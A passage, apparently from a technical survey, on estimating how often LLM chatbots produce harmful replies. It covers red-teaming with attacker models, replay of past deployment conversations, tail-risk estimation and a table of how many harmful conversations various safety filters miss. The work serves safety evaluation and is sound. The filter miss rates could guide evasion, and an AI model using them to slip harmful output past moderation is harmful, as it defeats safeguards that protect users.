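Rare failures also matter when a service has many users. If one conversation in a million goes badly wrong, a service with 100 million conversations a day will have about 100 such cases every day. A tester who sampled ordinary conversations at random would need about three million for a 95% chance of seeing one, while an attacker model that searches for failures may find the same fault within a few hours.

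People also learn from each other, so $m$ can change suddenly. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed one practitioner who took up red-teaming after Reddit users shared ChatGPT conversations that included detailed advice on robbery. In the worked example, if a trick spread from 0.01% of conversations to 0.5%, cases would rise from 140 per million to about 2,100, with no change in the chatbot. Such a rise can't be predicted from past traffic, but an attacker model might find the trick first.

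### Forecasting rare failures

Developers can also estimate how often a new model will fail by replaying real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers take users' conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details, and cut each conversation off at a certain point. The new model writes the next reply, and an audit checks it for misbehaviour. This needs no attacker and no guess about $m$, because real users wrote the messages. After release, the researchers compare the predicted failure rate with the rate in live traffic.

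The forecasts were close enough to be useful. In tests with GPT-5 models, they correctly predicted the direction of change in 92% of cases, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. A blog summary of the work, *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026), gives an average error of a factor of 1.75 when the replayed conversations were recent, so a forecast of 100 cases per million would mean a true figure of about 57 or 175. People without access to private logs can use public conversations instead. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with 100,000 conversations from WildChat.

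Replay regenerates only one reply, so it can't show what a hostile user would have written next. Old conversations also don't contain tricks that people invented later. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents replay as an addition to red-teaming. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* names agents that use tools as the hardest case, because a faithful replay may have to recreate the files and systems they were changing.

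Replaying past conversations can also miss the rarest failures. A replay of 100,000 conversations has less than a 10% chance of including a one-in-a-million failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) address this by estimating the probability that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour. The highest probability found rises predictably as the number of queries grows, and they extended that trend to forecast failures for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. The forecast assumes that future users will send the same kinds of query as those tested.

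Another approach makes the rare reply common and then corrects for having done so. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) creates an unsafe version of the target by altering its internal activity, samples replies from that version, and weights each one by how much less likely the original was to write it:

$$P(\text{harmful}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_u}\!\left[h(y)\,\frac{p_t(y)}{p_u(y)}\right]$$

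Here $p_t$ is the original target, $p_u$ is the unsafe version, and $h(y)$ is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise. If half of the unsafe version's replies are harmful and the original is 5,000 times less likely to write each of those, the estimate is 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000. The researchers can estimate probabilities of that size from 500 samples of the unsafe version. With 500 samples from the original, they would have only a 5% chance of seeing a harmful reply.

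This gives the probability of harm for a particular query, so a developer still has to know how often people send that query. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), for example, estimates of how often 12 models consume extreme amounts of computing resources vary substantially with the assumed mix of prompts as well as with the model.

A developer may also want to see what a rare failure would typically look like. An attacker model trained to elicit failures can find ones that are very unlikely in normal use. The methods in *PosteriorBench* (2026) instead search for conversations that show the unwanted behaviour and that the model is fairly likely to produce. None of the earlier training methods it tests beats the simple baseline of sampling from the model until the behaviour appears, then fine-tuning the model on those examples. For very rare behaviour, collecting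 the first examples could take an enormous number of samples.

### How bad the replies are

Cases per million give a mild insult and encouragement to self-harm the same weight. Deng, Zollo and colleagues (2025), in *QuEst*, measure the worst replies separately. They sent red-teaming prompts to eight chatbots, had a language model score each reply from 0 to 1 for toxicity, and estimated the average score of the worst 25%:

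$$\frac{1}{0.25}\int_{0.75}^{1} F^{-1}(p)\,dp$$

where $F^{-1}(p)$ is the score that a share $p$ of replies do not exceed. Suppose one chatbot's replies all score 0.2, while another's score 0 three times out of four and 0.8 the rest of the time. Both average 0.2, but the worst quarter averages 0.2 for one and 0.8 for the other.

To save money, Deng and colleagues had a small model score 2,000 replies and a larger one score a small sample, then used the sample to correct the small model's errors. This gave better estimates than the larger model's scores alone. But the correction only brings the estimates into line with the larger model's toxicity scores, which may differ from people's judgments.

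*RealHarm* grades severity by what happened to the company. An incident is high severity if, for example, it makes international news or forces the company to withdraw the chatbot. On this scale, a reply that badly hurt one user but attracted no attention would count as low severity. About 69% of the incidents led to no change in the system, 19% to a fix and 12% to a shutdown.

Harm to users is hard to judge from a transcript. Meshi and colleagues asked their shoppers how frustrated they had been, and asked other people to guess this from the conversation. The correlation between the guesses and the shoppers' answers was only 0.12, where 1 means perfect agreement about who was more frustrated and 0 means none. People may show distress over an insult more clearly than irritation with a shopping assistant, but researchers studying harm should still ask the users.

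### Filters around the chatbot

Red-teamers often test a model without filters, but users may be talking to one that has them. Le Jeune and colleagues ran their 68 harmful conversations through existing filters to see how many each filter would have caught. They also wrote a safe version of every conversation to count false alarms. The table shows some of the results.

| Filter | Harmful conversations flagged, out of 68 | Safe versions flagged, out of 68 |
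|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 7 | 0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 | 0 |
| Llama Guard with Prompt-Guard | 29 | 12 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 | 1 |
| LLM Guard | 52 | 35 |
| GPT-4o with a list of hazards | 61 | 5 |

The low counts for Perspective and OpenAI Moderation partly reflect the large share of incidents involving false information, which a toxicity filter isn't designed to detect. GPT-4o had some help, because its list of hazards came from the same incidents. (The false positive rates in the paper are higher than these counts imply, because they divide false alarms by all flagged conversations instead of by all safe ones.)

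Filters also look much more precise on a balanced test than they would in use. In the test, Azure's filter was right about 33 of the 34 conversations it flagged. At the same rates, it would flag about 1,000 of the 2,100 toxic conversations per million in the middle row of the worked example, along with nearly 15,000 harmless ones. The real number of false alarms would probably be lower, since the test's safe versions still contain provocative questions from users. One false alarm is also too few to estimate a rate well. Even so, a developer can't choose a filter without testing it on ordinary traffic.

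A figure applies to users only if the attacker is tested against the whole system, including its filters, and has the chance to adapt to it.

### When the attack fails

If an attacker fails in all $n$ independent attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about $3/n$. At that rate, $n$ straight failures would occur about 5% of the time, since $3/n$ approximately solves $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. After 300 failures the limit is 1%, or 10,000 successes per million conversations of the kind the attacker writes. If the attacker kept sending variations on one idea, the 300 attempts amount to far fewer independent ones, so the limit is higher.

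The limit doesn't apply to messages the attacker never sends. A chatbot could resist every deliberate attack in a test and still insult someone who asked an odd but innocent question, like some of the questions Perez and colleagues' zero-shot attacker generated.

If an attacker model is known to be effective, its failure against a chatbot is better evidence that adversaries would fail too. Researchers can check the attacker by running it on an older or unfiltered version of the same chatbot that has a known weakness. If it also fails there, the attacker may be weak, and its failure against the new version gives little reason for confidence in that version.
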